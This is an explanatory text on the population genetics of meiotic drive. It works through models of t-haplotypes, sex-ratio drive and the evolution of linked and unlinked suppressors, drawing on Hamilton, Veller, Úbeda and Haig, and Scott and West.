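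Maize gives a rough idea of how harmful a real driver would need to be to stop spreading. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* reports that plants with one copy of abnormal chromosome 10 pass it to 62 to 79 per cent of their ovules, yet its frequency in natural populations is only 0 to 33 per cent. At 70 per cent transmission, δ is 0.4 in female meiosis and 0 in male meiosis, or 0.2 on average. Holding the chromosome at 33 per cent would then require s to be about 0.6, if all of the harm came from having two copies. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes equal drive in both sexes, but it shows that mild harm would not be enough to hold the chromosome there.

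### Lethal in two copies, driving only in males

Many t-haplotypes in mice kill embryos that inherit two copies, and they bias inheritance only in males. Eggs and sperm therefore carry the driver at different frequencies, and the calculation has to treat them separately.

Let x be the share of adults that carry one copy. No adult has two. Females pass the haplotype to half of their eggs, so x/2 of all eggs carry it. Males pass it on at rate m, so mx of all successful sperm carry it. A share mx²/2 of embryos then inherit it from both parents and die. The embryos that inherit it from exactly one parent make up x/2 + mx − mx². The share of carriers among the next generation's adults is

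x′ = (x/2 + mx − mx²) / (1 − mx²/2)

The share stops changing when x′ = x, which simplifies to (1 − x)² = (1 − m)/m. The surviving carriers therefore settle at

x = 1 − √((1 − m)/m)

Each carrier has one driver and one ordinary allele, so the allele's frequency among adults is half of x.

| Male transmission rate, m | Adults that carry the driver | Allele frequency in adults | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|
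| 0.6 | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 45% | 40% |

At m = 0.9, the square root is one third, so two thirds of adults are carriers and the allele frequency is one third. Manser and colleagues predict the same frequencies. The simpler formula, which averages drive over the two sexes, would give only 57 per cent carriers.

Laboratory crosses support the main assumptions. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that carrier males mated to ordinary females passed the haplotype to 89.7 per cent of 175 pups. Carrier females mated to ordinary males passed it to 51.8 per cent of 203 pups, not significantly different from half. No pup in any cross had two copies.

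Crosses between two carriers did not fit as well. Because two-copy embryos die, about 91 per cent of the surviving pups should have been carriers, but only 78.6 per cent of 109 were. If weaker drive explains this, males with carrier mates passed on the haplotype at a rate of about 0.73. Including that lower rate in the model reduces the predicted share of carriers from 67 to about 58 per cent. Wild populations are much further from the prediction, with allele frequencies of 5 to 15 per cent. Biologists call this gap the t frequency paradox and attribute it to forces outside this model.

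### How sex-ratio drive can destroy a population

The harms described so far are fewer offspring or the death of some of them. A driver on a sex chromosome does a different kind of harm by changing the ratio of males to females. In species where males are XY and females are XX, a driving X gives its male carriers too many daughters and a driving Y gives them too many sons. A driving Y also escapes the brake described above, because no individual normally has two Y chromosomes.

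In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) modeled a Y chromosome that gets into all of its carriers' successful sperm. He started with one such Y among 1,000 males and assumed random mating and two offspring per mated female. A male with the driver passes it to all of his offspring, whereas an ordinary male passes his Y to only half. Sons with the driver find mates as easily as other males, so the ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles every generation.

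It reaches one to one after ten generations. By then the number of females, which also began at 1,000, has fallen to about 410. Two generations later about 67 remain, and in the fifteenth generation the expected number is less than one. The driver keeps its advantage even when hardly any females remain, because its success depends on how many sons its carriers leave compared with other males.

A driving X does the same more slowly. An X chromosome spends only about a third of its generations in males, where it can drive, so it spreads at about a third of the speed. The population grows at first, because there are more females to bear young. In Hamilton's model each male can fertilise only two females, and from generation 27 some females have no mate. The population then shrinks to extinction.

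Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, repeated this calculation for weaker driving X chromosomes. Suppose the driver has fixed and a fraction t of each male's offspring are daughters. If each son can fertilise w females and each female has z offspring, the population replaces itself when zw(1 − t) = 1, so the threshold is t = 1 − 1/(zw). Hamilton set both w and z to two, which gives a threshold of 75 per cent. A driver stronger than this leads to extinction. A weaker one still fixes, but the population survives with more females than males.

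Unlike other drivers, a driving X remains visible once fixed, because every male still has a Y for it to act against. Meng and Yamashita argue that a fruit fly gene called *Stellate* stays below the threshold because of how its protein is distributed. The protein tends to move with the Y chromosome in the first meiotic division and damages the sperm that receive it. In the second division it usually goes to only one of the two daughter cells, which spares about half of the Y-bearing sperm. Measured values of t ranged from 56 to 82 per cent and averaged 73, just under 75 per cent, the lowest threshold the model allows. The threshold would be higher in a species whose males mate often or whose females lay many eggs. If each male could fertilise ten females, for example, it would be 95 per cent. A suppressor on the Y also normally keeps *Stellate* switched off.

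Sex-ratio drive has destroyed real populations. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites collapses in laboratory colonies of *Drosophila* and the crash of a wild population of *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State, where a driving X had left only females. One crash in the field is little evidence of how often such crashes happen, because populations that die out leave few traces.

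The risk also depends on how well carriers compete. *X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution* followed fly lines carrying a driving X for 11 generations, starting from an average driver frequency of 32.5 per cent. In lines kept as pairs, where males did not compete for mates or fertilisations, the driver became more common and the broods more female. In the two treatments that allowed competition, both trends reversed after the first generation.

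Hamilton thought that driving Y chromosomes were rarely found because a species prone to them could not last long. He also described ways a population might survive. If animals mate mainly with their neighbours, a driving Y destroys only its local group, and ordinary migrants can refill the empty area. Or a mutation on the X or on an autosome (any chromosome other than X and Y) might disable the driving Y. Hamilton argued that such a mutation would spread because its carriers would have more daughters when females were scarce, and that it would slow the driving Y but never stop it.

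## Why genes elsewhere in the genome are selected to restore fairness

A suppressor is an allele that reduces or removes a driver's bias, such as the mutation that Hamilton expected to disable a driving Y chromosome. Enhancer alleles, like those on SD chromosomes, strengthen the bias. Geneticists call both modifiers. Whether selection favours a modifier depends largely on how closely it is linked to the driver.

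### An unlinked gene bears the cost without the gain

In the earlier example, the unlinked allele shared the harm the driver caused without benefiting from its biased transmission. A mutation at the unlinked locus that stopped the bias would therefore lose nothing and could be passed on to more or healthier descendants. This is the core of Leigh's 1971 argument.

Ilan Eshel generalised the argument in 1985. He analysed a locus with two alleles and an unlinked modifier that controls how often each allele gets into the gametes. Selection always favoured modifiers that moved this share towards one half and opposed those that moved it away. Veller notes that Leigh had obtained similar results, as had Glenys Thomson and Marcus Feldman in 1976. Úbeda and Haig give the intuition in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation* (2005). An unlinked modifier that helps one allele occurs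 with the rival allele just as often, so the gains and losses from the bias cancel, leaving only the effect on the offspring's fitness.

The geneticist James Crow made the argument widely known. In *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* (1991), he pointed to the many modifiers that change the strength of SD and described selection on unlinked modifiers as a mechanism for removing cheaters. He thought that unlinked genes were "mainly responsible for keeping the Mendelian system honest" (quoted in Veller). In an organism with 20 equal pairs of chromosomes, 95 per cent of loci are unlinked to any given driver.

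The number of genes that would benefit from fair meiosis does not determine whether it is restored, though. Each suppressor has to arise by mutation in a single individual and then spread through its own advantage, which may be very small.

### How a suppressor ends up in fitter offspring

The earlier driver, with δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, settles at a frequency of p = 0.5. A dominant suppressor, M, then appears at an unlinked locus and restores the even split. M has no other effect, and like any ordinary allele it goes to half of its carrier's gametes.

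M's carriers are therefore no healthier than anyone else, and M gets no extra share of their offspring, so it can spread only by ending up in fitter offspring. An offspring that receives D from one parent has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it from the other too, which would reduce its reproductive success by 10 per cent. So receiving D from one parent reduces reproductive success by 5 per cent on average (ps).

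Half of M's carriers have one copy of D and one of the ordinary allele, d. In these parents, M reduces the share of gametes with D from 52.5 to 50 per cent, so M's copies go into the next generation with D less often. The difference averages 1.25 percentage points over all of M's carriers.

The difference persists beyond one generation. When an M carrier reproduces, each M copy it passes on is equally likely to be accompanied by the allele from the same grandparent or the one from the other grandparent. Half of the difference therefore persists each generation, and suppression adds another 1.25 percentage points. The gap grows from 1.25 to 1.88 to 2.19 points and levels off at 2.5. From then on, D accompanies 47.5 per cent of M copies, while it makes up 50 per cent of alleles in the whole population.

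This is linkage disequilibrium, the same kind of association that selection maintains between the parts of SD. Despite the name, it doesn't require linkage. M creates the association by suppressing the drive, and linkage only affects how quickly recombination breaks it up.

M's advantage per generation is the gap multiplied by the cost of receiving D, or 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125. In symbols, the share of parents with one copy of D is 2p(1 − p), suppression changes their gametes by δ/2, and the accumulated association is twice what one generation produces. Multiplying these by the cost ps gives Veller's formula for the advantage:

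s_M ≈ 2p²(1 − p)δs

An unlinked suppressor has a small advantage, an eighth of one per cent, and spreads because its own copies end up with the driver less often. The population becomes fitter if the suppressor spreads, but selection for the suppressor does not depend on that benefit.

### Selection pulls linked genes in both directions

A gene on the same chromosome pair as a driver may share the driver's gain, depending on how far it is from the driver and which of the two chromosomes it is on. In the earlier example, the carrier has 80 offspring and its driver gets into 90 per cent of gametes. The table shows how many of those offspring inherit each of two rival alleles at a second locus, one that started on the driver's chromosome and one that started on the opposite chromosome. Without the driver, the carrier would have 100 offspring and each allele would reach 50 of them.

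| Recombination fraction | Allele that started beside the driver | Allele on the opposite chromosome |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 72 | 8 |
| r = 0.1 | 66 | 14 |
| r = 0.25 | 56 | 24 |
| r = 0.4 | 46 | 34 |
| r = 1/2 | 40 | 40 |

An allele that starts beside the driver does better than it would in an ordinary organism if r is less than about 0.34. An allele that starts beside the driver's rival does worse at every distance, and worst when it is closest. Selection at a single locus can therefore favor both a mutation that strengthens the drive, if it arises beside the driver, and a mutation that stops the drive, if it arises beside the driver's rival.

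Modifier theory also distinguishes linked from unlinked genes. Liberman (1976), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, studied a locus that keeps both of its alleles under fair segregation, and found that this state is never stable when the modifier is linked, however loosely. Thomson and Feldman reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Úbeda and Haig explain that a linked modifier favouring either allele can invade, because it tends to be inherited with the allele it favours and so shares that allele's gain.

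Hartl (1975), an earlier paper also called *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, modelled a driver that already biased inheritance and killed individuals with two copies. In the model, rare suppressors always became more common, even partial ones, but enhancers did so only if they were linked tightly enough to the driver. Enhancers of such a driver therefore must meet a stricter condition to spread than modifiers of a fair locus, probably because an enhancer that often separates from the driver gains little from the drive and still ends up in embryos that die.

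Alleles that change the rate of crossing-over can also modify drive. Brandvain and Coop (2012), in *Scrambling eggs*, found that alleles that change recombination in females can spread by suppressing harmful drive if they are unlinked to the driver, or by enhancing drive if they are tightly linked to it.

Some genes linked to the SD locus enhance its drive, while others, the immune *Responder* alleles on ordinary chromosomes, resist it. Hartl (1977), in *Mechanism of a case of genetic coadaptation in populations of Drosophila melanogaster*, examined a variant that resists SD in a laboratory population more than 200 generations old. Selection favoured the variant because of this resistance, and the variant largely preserved Mendelian inheritance.

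When recombination is blocked, more genes can gain from drive. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* notes that the argument for exact Mendelian segregation applies to genes that recombine freely. It doesn't apply to genes inside the inversions of SD and the t-haplotype, or to most of the X and Y, which do not recombine with each other. Leigh called a small group of loci that gains this way a cabal.

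### Veller's comparison of linked and unlinked suppressors

Linked suppressors have a larger advantage, but suppressors can usually arise at more unlinked loci than linked ones. Veller (2022) examined which kind is more likely to stop a driver.

In Veller's model, individuals mate at random, each can act as both mother and father, and D is already at its equilibrium frequency of p = δ/s when a single copy of M appears by mutation. Most new alleles, even useful ones, disappear by chance within a few generations because their first few carriers may not pass them on. Veller calculated M's establishment probability, the chance that it escapes this early loss. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that for an allele with a small advantage, this probability is about twice the advantage.

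If M arises at the driver's own locus or very close to it, its fate depends on which allele it happens to land beside. With probability p it lands beside D. It then stays with a harmful allele whose drive it has just disabled, and almost certainly dies out. With probability 1 − p it lands beside d. Its copies then always sit in individuals with a reproductive success of 1, while the population average is 1 − p²s, so M has an advantage of about p²s. The average establishment probability is

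E(linked) ≈ (1 − p) × 2p²s = 2p²(1 − p)s

For an unlinked suppressor, doubling the advantage worked out above gives

E(unlinked) ≈ 4p²(1 − p)δs

In the example with δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the tightly linked suppressor has a 1 in 40 chance of becoming established, and the unlinked one has a 1 in 400 chance. Both are much more likely to succeed than an allele with no advantage, which would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over a population of 10,000.

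Veller checked these formulas with simulations of 10,000 individuals. Each run ended when M disappeared, when D disappeared, or when M passed 99 per cent, and he counted the last two outcomes as establishment. The simulations agreed well with the formulas.

The ratio of the unlinked to the linked probability is 2δ, here one tenth. It rises with the strength of the drive because M creates a larger association when it removes a stronger drive, which helps the unlinked suppressor. The ratio does not depend on the harm, because harm multiplies the advantages of both kinds of suppressor equally. Veller found this surprising. A common interpretation is that linked suppressors gain by avoiding the bias and unlinked ones by avoiding the harm, which would imply that a more harmful driver tilts the balance towards unlinked suppressors.

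Veller adds that a linked suppressor does avoid the bias, but gets its advantage from being an ordinary allele permanently joined to the healthier allele. The distinction is partly a matter of how the advantage is counted. At the resting point p equals δ/s, so p²s equals pδ, the proportion of copies that an ordinary d allele loses to the driver each generation. Both quantities are 0.025 in the example.

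If we hold δ at 0.05 and raise s from 0.1 to 0.25, the driver becomes more harmful but also rarer, and its resting frequency falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The establishment probability of an unlinked suppressor falls from 0.0025 to 0.0016. A driver kept rare by its own harm therefore creates little selection for suppressors. For a given drive strength, both formulas reach their maximum when the driver rests at a frequency of one half, so s = 0.1 is the most favourable case for suppression at δ = 0.05.

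### How many chromosomes it takes

A suppressor at an unlinked locus is more likely to establish than a tightly linked one only if δ is greater than one half. Most drivers work in only one sex, which limits δ to one half when averaged over the sexes. A suppressor at any one unlinked locus is therefore usually less likely to establish than a tightly linked one, so unlinked loci can produce more suppressors overall only if there are enough of them.

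Suppose that there is no crossing-over, that a gamete has n chromosomes of equal length, and that suppressor mutations are equally common everywhere. There are then n − 1 unlinked loci for every linked one, and each has 2δ times the linked locus's chance. Unlinked suppression is more likely if 2δ(n − 1) is greater than 1, which means

n > 1 + 1/(2δ)

With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 11 chromosomes. The table gives the results for other drive strengths, with the driver at an equilibrium frequency of one half in every row. The formulas assume weak drive and weak selection, so the last row is only approximate.

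| Drive strength, δ | Tightly linked suppressor establishes | Unlinked suppressor establishes | Chromosomes needed for unlinked suppression to be likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.04% | More than 26 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.25% | More than 11 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% | More than 6 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 6.25% | More than 3 |

Unequal chromosomes raise the threshold, because a driver is more likely to be on a long chromosome, which has more linked loci. With three equal chromosomes, two thirds of all pairs of loci are unlinked. If the three have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the genome, 62 per cent of pairs are unlinked. At δ = 0.25, the equal genome is exactly at the threshold, while in the unequal one linked suppression is slightly more likely.

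Crossing-over reduces the average advantage of loci on the driver's own chromosome. In Veller's simulations, a suppressor's establishment probability fell steadily as the recombination fraction increased. For loosely linked loci it is about 2p²(1 − p)sδ/r, because slower recombination lets a larger association build up. In the example, a suppressor at r = 0.25 has about twice the chance of an unlinked one, still far below the chance of one right beside the driver. Fewer than 11 chromosomes may therefore be enough, but two equal chromosomes never are, because half of the loci are then linked to the driver, and linked loci do better on average.

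The driver's position also matters. On a chromosome one Morgan long (an average of one crossover per gamete), a driver in the middle is at most half a Morgan from any other gene on the chromosome, a recombination fraction of about 0.32. A driver at the tip can be a full Morgan from another gene (about 0.43), and has close neighbours on only one side. Veller concluded that populations should suppress drivers in the middle of a chromosome sooner. If so, species whose centromeres lie near the middle of their chromosomes should suppress centromere drive faster, other things being equal.

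When drive is strong, unlinked genes are the usual source of suppression even in species with only a few chromosomes, as Leigh and Crow believed. SD is a good example, since its δ is near one half when averaged over the sexes. The resistance that Chang and colleagues found in flies came mainly from unlinked suppressors, as this predicts. For weak drivers, linked genes may do most of the suppressing unless the species has many chromosomes.

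### When the suppressor has a cost of its own

So far M has had no side effects, but Veller points to known cases in which suppressors reduce their carriers' fitness. If a suppressor has an advantage of s_M from restoring fairness and its side effects reduce fitness by c, its net advantage is s_M − c and its establishment probability is about twice that. If c is larger than s_M, selection removes the suppressor.

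In the example, an unlinked suppressor has an advantage of 0.00125, and a tightly linked one that lands beside d has an advantage of 0.025. There are three ranges of cost:

- Below 0.00125, both kinds can spread.
- Between 0.00125 and 0.025, only tightly linked suppressors can.
- Above 0.025, neither can, and the driver stays unsuppressed.

A fitness reduction of just over 0.125 per cent is therefore enough to stop any unlinked suppressor from spreading, no matter how many unlinked loci the genome has. A reduction that small would be very hard to measure.

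Smaller costs also shift the balance towards the linked suppressor. If c is 0.001, the unlinked suppressor's establishment probability falls by 80 per cent, from 0.0025 to 0.0005, while the linked suppressor's falls by 4 per cent, from 0.025 to 0.024. The linked suppressor is then 48 times as likely to establish as the unlinked one, up from 10 times. Without crossing-over, the genome would need more than 49 chromosomes, rather than more than 11, for unlinked suppression to be more likely.

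This is the most serious difficulty for the idea that the many unlinked loci keep inheritance fair. Their number matters only if suppressing drive benefits each locus more than it harms it. The difficulty is much smaller when drive is strong, because the advantage to an unlinked suppressor rises steeply with δ. In the table above, an unlinked suppressor could reduce fitness by up to about 0.03 at δ = 0.25 and still be favoured, compared with 0.0002 at δ = 0.02.

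Partial suppression, however, leaves the ratio of 2δ unchanged. If M removes only half of the bias, its establishment probability falls by about half whether or not it is linked.

### What the model leaves out

Veller models one suppressor at a time, assuming that each either becomes established or disappears before the next arises. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out competition between suppressors and the combined effect of several partial ones.

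The assumption of equal mutation rates is probably wrong for many drivers. Some suppressors work through RNA that matches the driver's sequence, which favours mutations at or near the driver. If a driver attacks a particular DNA sequence, a change in that sequence also produces resistance at a linked locus. In other cases only a few genes can produce a suppressor, and these will usually lie on other chromosomes.

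How long suppression takes also depends on the supply of mutations. Suppose that a suppressor mutation arises at a given locus once in a million gametes, in a population of 10,000. If only one unlinked locus in the example could produce a suppressor, the average wait for one to establish would be about 20,000 generations. If 100 unlinked loci could, the average wait would be about 200 generations.

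The model also assumes that only individuals with two copies of D suffer harm. Veller repeated the calculation for a locus where individuals with two different alleles are the fittest and again found a ratio of 2δ. But some drivers spread to the whole population instead of settling at an intermediate frequency. A suppressor of such a driver has to arise and become common before the driver fixes, because it has nothing to suppress afterwards. The model does not cover whether a suppressor can do this in time.

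The model probably also understates the advantage of an unlinked suppressor, because it assumes that M has no effect on the fertility of its own carriers. Drivers that destroy sperm reduce the number of working sperm a male produces. Úbeda and Haig note that this can lower his fertility when the sperm of several males compete. An unlinked suppressor that saved those sperm would help its carriers immediately, in addition to the slower benefit from its association with d.

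M suppresses one particular driver, but selection can also favour changes that hinder drivers in general, including changes to meiosis itself. Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, argued that genes that increase crossing-over spread because they break up drive systems.

### Unlinked genes do not always favour fairness

Eshel assumed that a modifier biases eggs and sperm equally. Úbeda and Haig reviewed the known cases of drive on ordinary chromosomes and found none with the same bias in both sexes. When they reworked the theory to let modifiers act differently in males and females, fair segregation was no longer stable.

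Suppose individuals with two different alleles at a locus always survive, while those with two identical alleles survive half the time. Under fair meiosis and with both alleles equally common, half the offspring have two different alleles, and average survival is 75 per cent. If all sperm carried one allele and all eggs the other, every offspring would have two different alleles and survive. Úbeda and Haig call this all-and-none segregation. In their model, unlinked modifiers that establish it can replace fair segregation, and no unlinked modifier can then displace it.

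In at least 57 species of flowering plants in seven genera, including some evening primroses, all of the pollen carries one set of chromosomes and all of the egg-producing spores carry the other. Most of these species fertilise themselves.

The reason it is so rare is less clear. Úbeda and Haig suggest that a modifier usually has to change segregation in both sexes at once, in opposite directions. In the example, a father who puts one allele into all of his sperm gains nothing if the mother's eggs are still an even mixture, because half of the offspring still have two identical alleles. Even a modifier with the right effect in both sexes spreads slowly at first, because it benefits only when a sperm and an egg that both carry it meet, and both are rare.

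Selection is much stronger when an allele's effect depends on which parent it came from, as with some genes that are active only when inherited from one particular parent. A change in one sex is then enough. Úbeda and Haig think such loci may rarely keep two alleles for long. They also point out that chromosomes passed only through eggs, or only through sperm, could accumulate mutations that damage the other sex's function, which might drive such species extinct.

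Their objection doesn't undermine the case for suppressing a harmful driver, because a driver that harms individuals with two copies gives no special advantage to those with one. It does mean that selection on unlinked genes favours modifiers that put their own copies into fitter offspring, whether or not those modifiers make meiosis fair. Restoring fairness does this when the bias comes from a harmful driver, but at some loci a coordinated bias would do it better. Úbeda and Haig concluded that biologists do not fully understand the forces that maintain Mendel's law in most organisms.

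### After a suppressor establishes

An established suppressor is unlikely to disappear by chance, but it may still be rare. The unlinked suppressor in the example becomes established at about 400 copies, which is 2 per cent of the alleles in a population of 10,000. With an advantage of 0.00125 per generation, it would need about 3,000 more generations to reach a frequency of 50 per cent, and longer in practice because its advantage shrinks as the driver declines. A linked suppressor with an advantage of 0.025 would make the same increase in about 160 generations. Biologists may therefore observe a driver while its suppressor is still spreading.

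As M becomes common, D loses its transmission bias but remains harmful. If every individual carried M, D would be an ordinary harmful allele and selection would remove it, though slowly if only individuals with two copies were harmed. In the example, D would take about 210 generations to fall from 50 to 5 per cent, and about 1,000 to reach 1 per cent.

M loses its advantage as D disappears. If M does not reduce fitness, its frequency then changes only by chance. If it does, M becomes rarer. For example, if M reduces fitness by 0.0005, the formula for a rare suppressor gives it a net advantage only while D makes up more than about 26 per cent of the alleles at its locus. Below that level M declines, and D can start to spread again if it has not vanished by then.

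This can produce repeated cycles. *Intragenomic conflict produces sex ratio dynamics that favor maternal sex ratio distorters* describes simulations of elements that bias the sex ratio towards females. When suppressors reduced fitness only slightly and the distorters were harmful, the suppressor spread, the distorter disappeared, the suppressor was lost, and the distorter returned. When suppressors reduced fitness a lot and the bias was moderate or small, the suppressors stayed below 5 per cent and the bias persisted. These distorters pass from mothers to offspring outside the chromosomes, so they are not meiotic drivers, but the feedback is similar because a suppressor still reduces fitness as its benefit shrinks.

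Charlesworth and Hartl (1978), in *Population Dynamics of the Segregation Distorter Polymorphism of Drosophila melanogaster*, modelled the two core loci of SD, the killer and *Responder*. The suppressor here is the immune *Responder*, which is linked to the killer. They found that SD and ordinary chromosomes can persist together only if the killer and *Responder* are tightly enough linked. The frequencies usually swung widely around their equilibrium before settling. These swings die out, unlike the endless cycles in the sex-ratio simulations, but a biologist who sampled a fly population at two different times could still find very different frequencies.

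The model predicted the make-up of natural and laboratory populations well, but only after Charlesworth and Hartl restricted the fertilities of certain genotypes. The fit shows that the model can account for the data, but is weaker evidence that it is the right explanation. A plausible reason for the swings is that each type of chromosome does well when another is common. SD gains when sensitive chromosomes are common, immune chromosomes gain when SD is common, and sensitive chromosomes can recover when SD is rare if a large *Responder* block benefits its carriers.

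Suppression can also leave the distorter in the population. In Scott and West's models, populations usually lost a distorter once suppression had evolved. The exception was a suppressor that is always active, even when the distorter is absent. It spread to every individual, and the distorter remained without any visible effect. Crosses within the population would then give ordinary Mendelian ratios. Only a cross with a population that lacked the suppressor would reveal the distorter, and biologists have found hidden distorters in hybrids this way.

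## When a group of genes gains from a distorted trait

Veller's suppressor stops a driver's bias but doesn't improve its carrier's health, so its advantage is tiny. A suppressor gains much more by silencing a selfish gene that spreads by changing a trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. In that case the changed trait is itself the harm, so silencing the gene removes the harm at once. Scott and West call such genes trait distorters, and in 2019 they modelled when the rest of the genome can stop them.

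The question came from a puzzle about sex ratios. Behavioural ecologists predict traits by assuming that organisms act as if to maximise their own reproductive success. This assumption indicates the direction of selection and doesn't require organisms to be perfect. It has predicted sex ratios especially well, yet many of the clearest known examples of selfish genes also affect sex ratios. If those genes often controlled sex ratios, the predictions should have failed.

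### The cabal and the commonwealth

A male fly passes his X chromosome only to his daughters and his Y chromosome only to his sons. Every gene on his X would therefore gain if he fathered more daughters, and every gene on his Y if he fathered more sons. His other chromosomes go to offspring of both sexes, so a skewed brood gives them no extra copies. They lose if the skew spreads, because the male then produces too few of the scarcer sex, whose members leave more offspring on average.

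Leigh contrasted the cabal with the "commonwealth", his name for the rest of the genome. Scott and West make the two terms precise by grouping genes by inheritance pattern, since genes with the same pattern gain from the same trait values. The cabal contains every gene whose pattern favours shifting a particular trait in a particular direction. Membership therefore depends on the trait, so a gene on the X chromosome belongs to the cabal for female-biased broods but to the commonwealth for wing length.

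They estimated the size of three cabals as a share of all the genes in the genome. The Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, which would gain from extra sons, has about 0.1 per cent of the fly's genes. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, which only mothers pass on, would gain from extra daughters. Together they make up about 4 per cent of the genes. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, plasmids (small DNA molecules that can move between cells) hold about 3.6 per cent of the genes on average, though this varies between strains.

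### When a distorter and its suppressor spread

The basic model has one distorter and one suppressor, on different chromosomes. The distorter shifts the trait by an amount k away from the value best for the individual. A parent with one copy passes it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, where t is the transmission bias, playing the same role as δ in the earlier models. The shift also reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c_trait. Both t and c_trait increase with k.

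If an ordinary parent has 100 offspring, a rare distorter's carrier has 100(1 − c_trait), and the distorter reaches a fraction (1 + t)/2 of them. It spreads if that number is more than 50, which simplifies to

c_trait < t(1 − c_trait)

The left side is the loss from having fewer offspring, and the right side is the gain from being passed to a larger share of them. In this model, one copy does as much harm as two, so a distorter that can spread when rare eventually replaces the ordinary allele completely, and every individual then has the distorted trait.

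The suppressor silences the distorter completely and restores the trait. It acts only when the distorter is present, and then reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c_sup. In a population where everyone has the distorter, an individual without the suppressor has 1 − c_trait times the normal number of offspring and one with it has 1 − c_sup times that number. The suppressor therefore spreads if

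c_sup < c_trait

Scott and West illustrate the two conditions with c_sup = 0.15, t = 0.87k and c_trait = 0.9k^1.5. The suppressor becomes advantageous once 0.9k^1.5 exceeds 0.15, which happens at a k of about 0.30. The table applies these values to distorters of different strengths.

| Distortion, k | Offspring that inherit the distorter from a single-copy parent | Offspring lost, c_trait | Distorter spreads when rare? | Suppressor pays? |
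|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 3% | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 59% | 8% | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 63% | 14.8% | Yes | No, but nearly |
| 0.4 | 67% | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 72% | 32% | No | Not needed |

Distorters with a strength below about 0.30 spread and persist. Between about 0.30 and 0.47 they spread, but suppressors then spread and the distorter disappears. Above that, the distorter is too harmful to spread.

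The suppressor's advantage can be large. At k = 0.4, individuals with the suppressor have 85 offspring for every 77 that others have, a gain of about 10 per cent. In Veller's example, the gain for an unlinked suppressor was about an eighth of one per cent. The gains differ partly because everyone has the distorter in Scott and West's model, while Veller's driver stays at a frequency of one half, but mainly because Scott and West's suppressor protects its own carrier from the harm.

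The result therefore depends on the source of the harm. Restoring a brood's sex ratio undoes the damage that a skewed ratio causes. But if the harm comes from mutations locked into the driver's block of chromosome, silencing the driver leaves those mutations in place, and the suppressor gets only the smaller advantage that Veller calculated.

Under this condition, an unsuppressed distorter can reduce reproduction by any amount up to c_sup. With the illustrative figures, every individual could lose almost 15 per cent of its offspring and selection would still not favour suppression. Scott and West argue that c_sup is usually low, because cells can silence a gene by destroying its RNA before they make any protein. They cite *nmy*, which does this to the sex-ratio distorter *Dox* in fruit flies. If c_sup is 0.001 instead of 0.15, a distorter can reduce reproduction by no more than a thousandth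 before selection favours suppression. The claim that surviving distorters are negligible therefore depends on an estimate of c_sup, which Scott and West infer from the mechanism.

Strong distorters also tend to disappear faster once selection favors suppression. Scott and West tracked allele frequencies across generations for a wide range of parameter values. The more harmful the distorter was relative to its suppressor, the sooner it disappeared, but a larger transmission bias kept it in the population for longer. A stronger distorter could therefore outlast a weaker one if it gained a lot of transmission with little additional harm.

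### Why distorters evolve towards suppression

A weak distorter might escape suppression by staying weak, but selection on the distorter itself often prevents this. Suppose a mutation produces a stronger version, which raises the transmission bias by Δt and the harm by Δc. The new version spreads if

Δt(1 − c_new) > Δc

where c_new is the harm it causes. The inequality is the same comparison as before, now between two versions of the distorter. Small mutations in this direction accumulate until the next gain in transmission would only just match the next loss of offspring. Scott and West call this strength the target. If the harm at the target exceeds c_sup, the distorter evolves past the line where suppression pays and brings about its own removal.

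They tested this with a simulation of 2,000 individuals over 20,000 generations, in which the strengths of both the distorter and the suppressor could mutate. Each allele had a 1 per cent chance of mutating per generation. The simulation used t = k, c_trait = k/2 and c_sup = 0.1, so suppression becomes advantageous at k = 0.2, while the target is 1, the highest strength allowed. The average strengths of the distorter and the suppressor rose together at first, and then the distorters disappeared.

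The outcome is less clear with the figures in the table, where the harm accelerates as k grows. The target is about 0.301, and selection starts to favour suppression at about 0.303. A distorter evolving in very small steps would stop just below that threshold, reducing everyone's reproduction by nearly 15 per cent. A larger mutation could still cross the threshold. For example, a version that jumped from 0.2 to 0.33 would spread, and selection would then favour suppression.

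So distorters do not always evolve into the range where suppression removes them. Scott and West found that substantial distortion persisted only when the target was high and suppression reduced fitness substantially. If the target is low, distorters escape suppression but do little harm. Scott and West's conclusion that distorters tend to bring about their own end is reasonable if suppression reduces fitness only slightly, because the threshold for suppression is then so low that nearly any amount of distortion useful to the distorter exceeds it.

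### Sex ratios, family help and bacterial enzymes

Scott and West built three models of particular conflicts. They explain in their companion post that they started with sex ratios alone and held back a narrower paper on that subject to see whether the same thing happened to other selfish genes. They wrote the general model last, after the three cases had given similar results. Because the general model came from these cases, their agreement with it is not an independent test.

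In the sex-ratio case, a driving X chromosome kills sperm that carry the Y, and the suppressor is on an autosome. Unlike in the general model, the gain and the harm both change as the driver spreads, because sons become more valuable as males become scarce.

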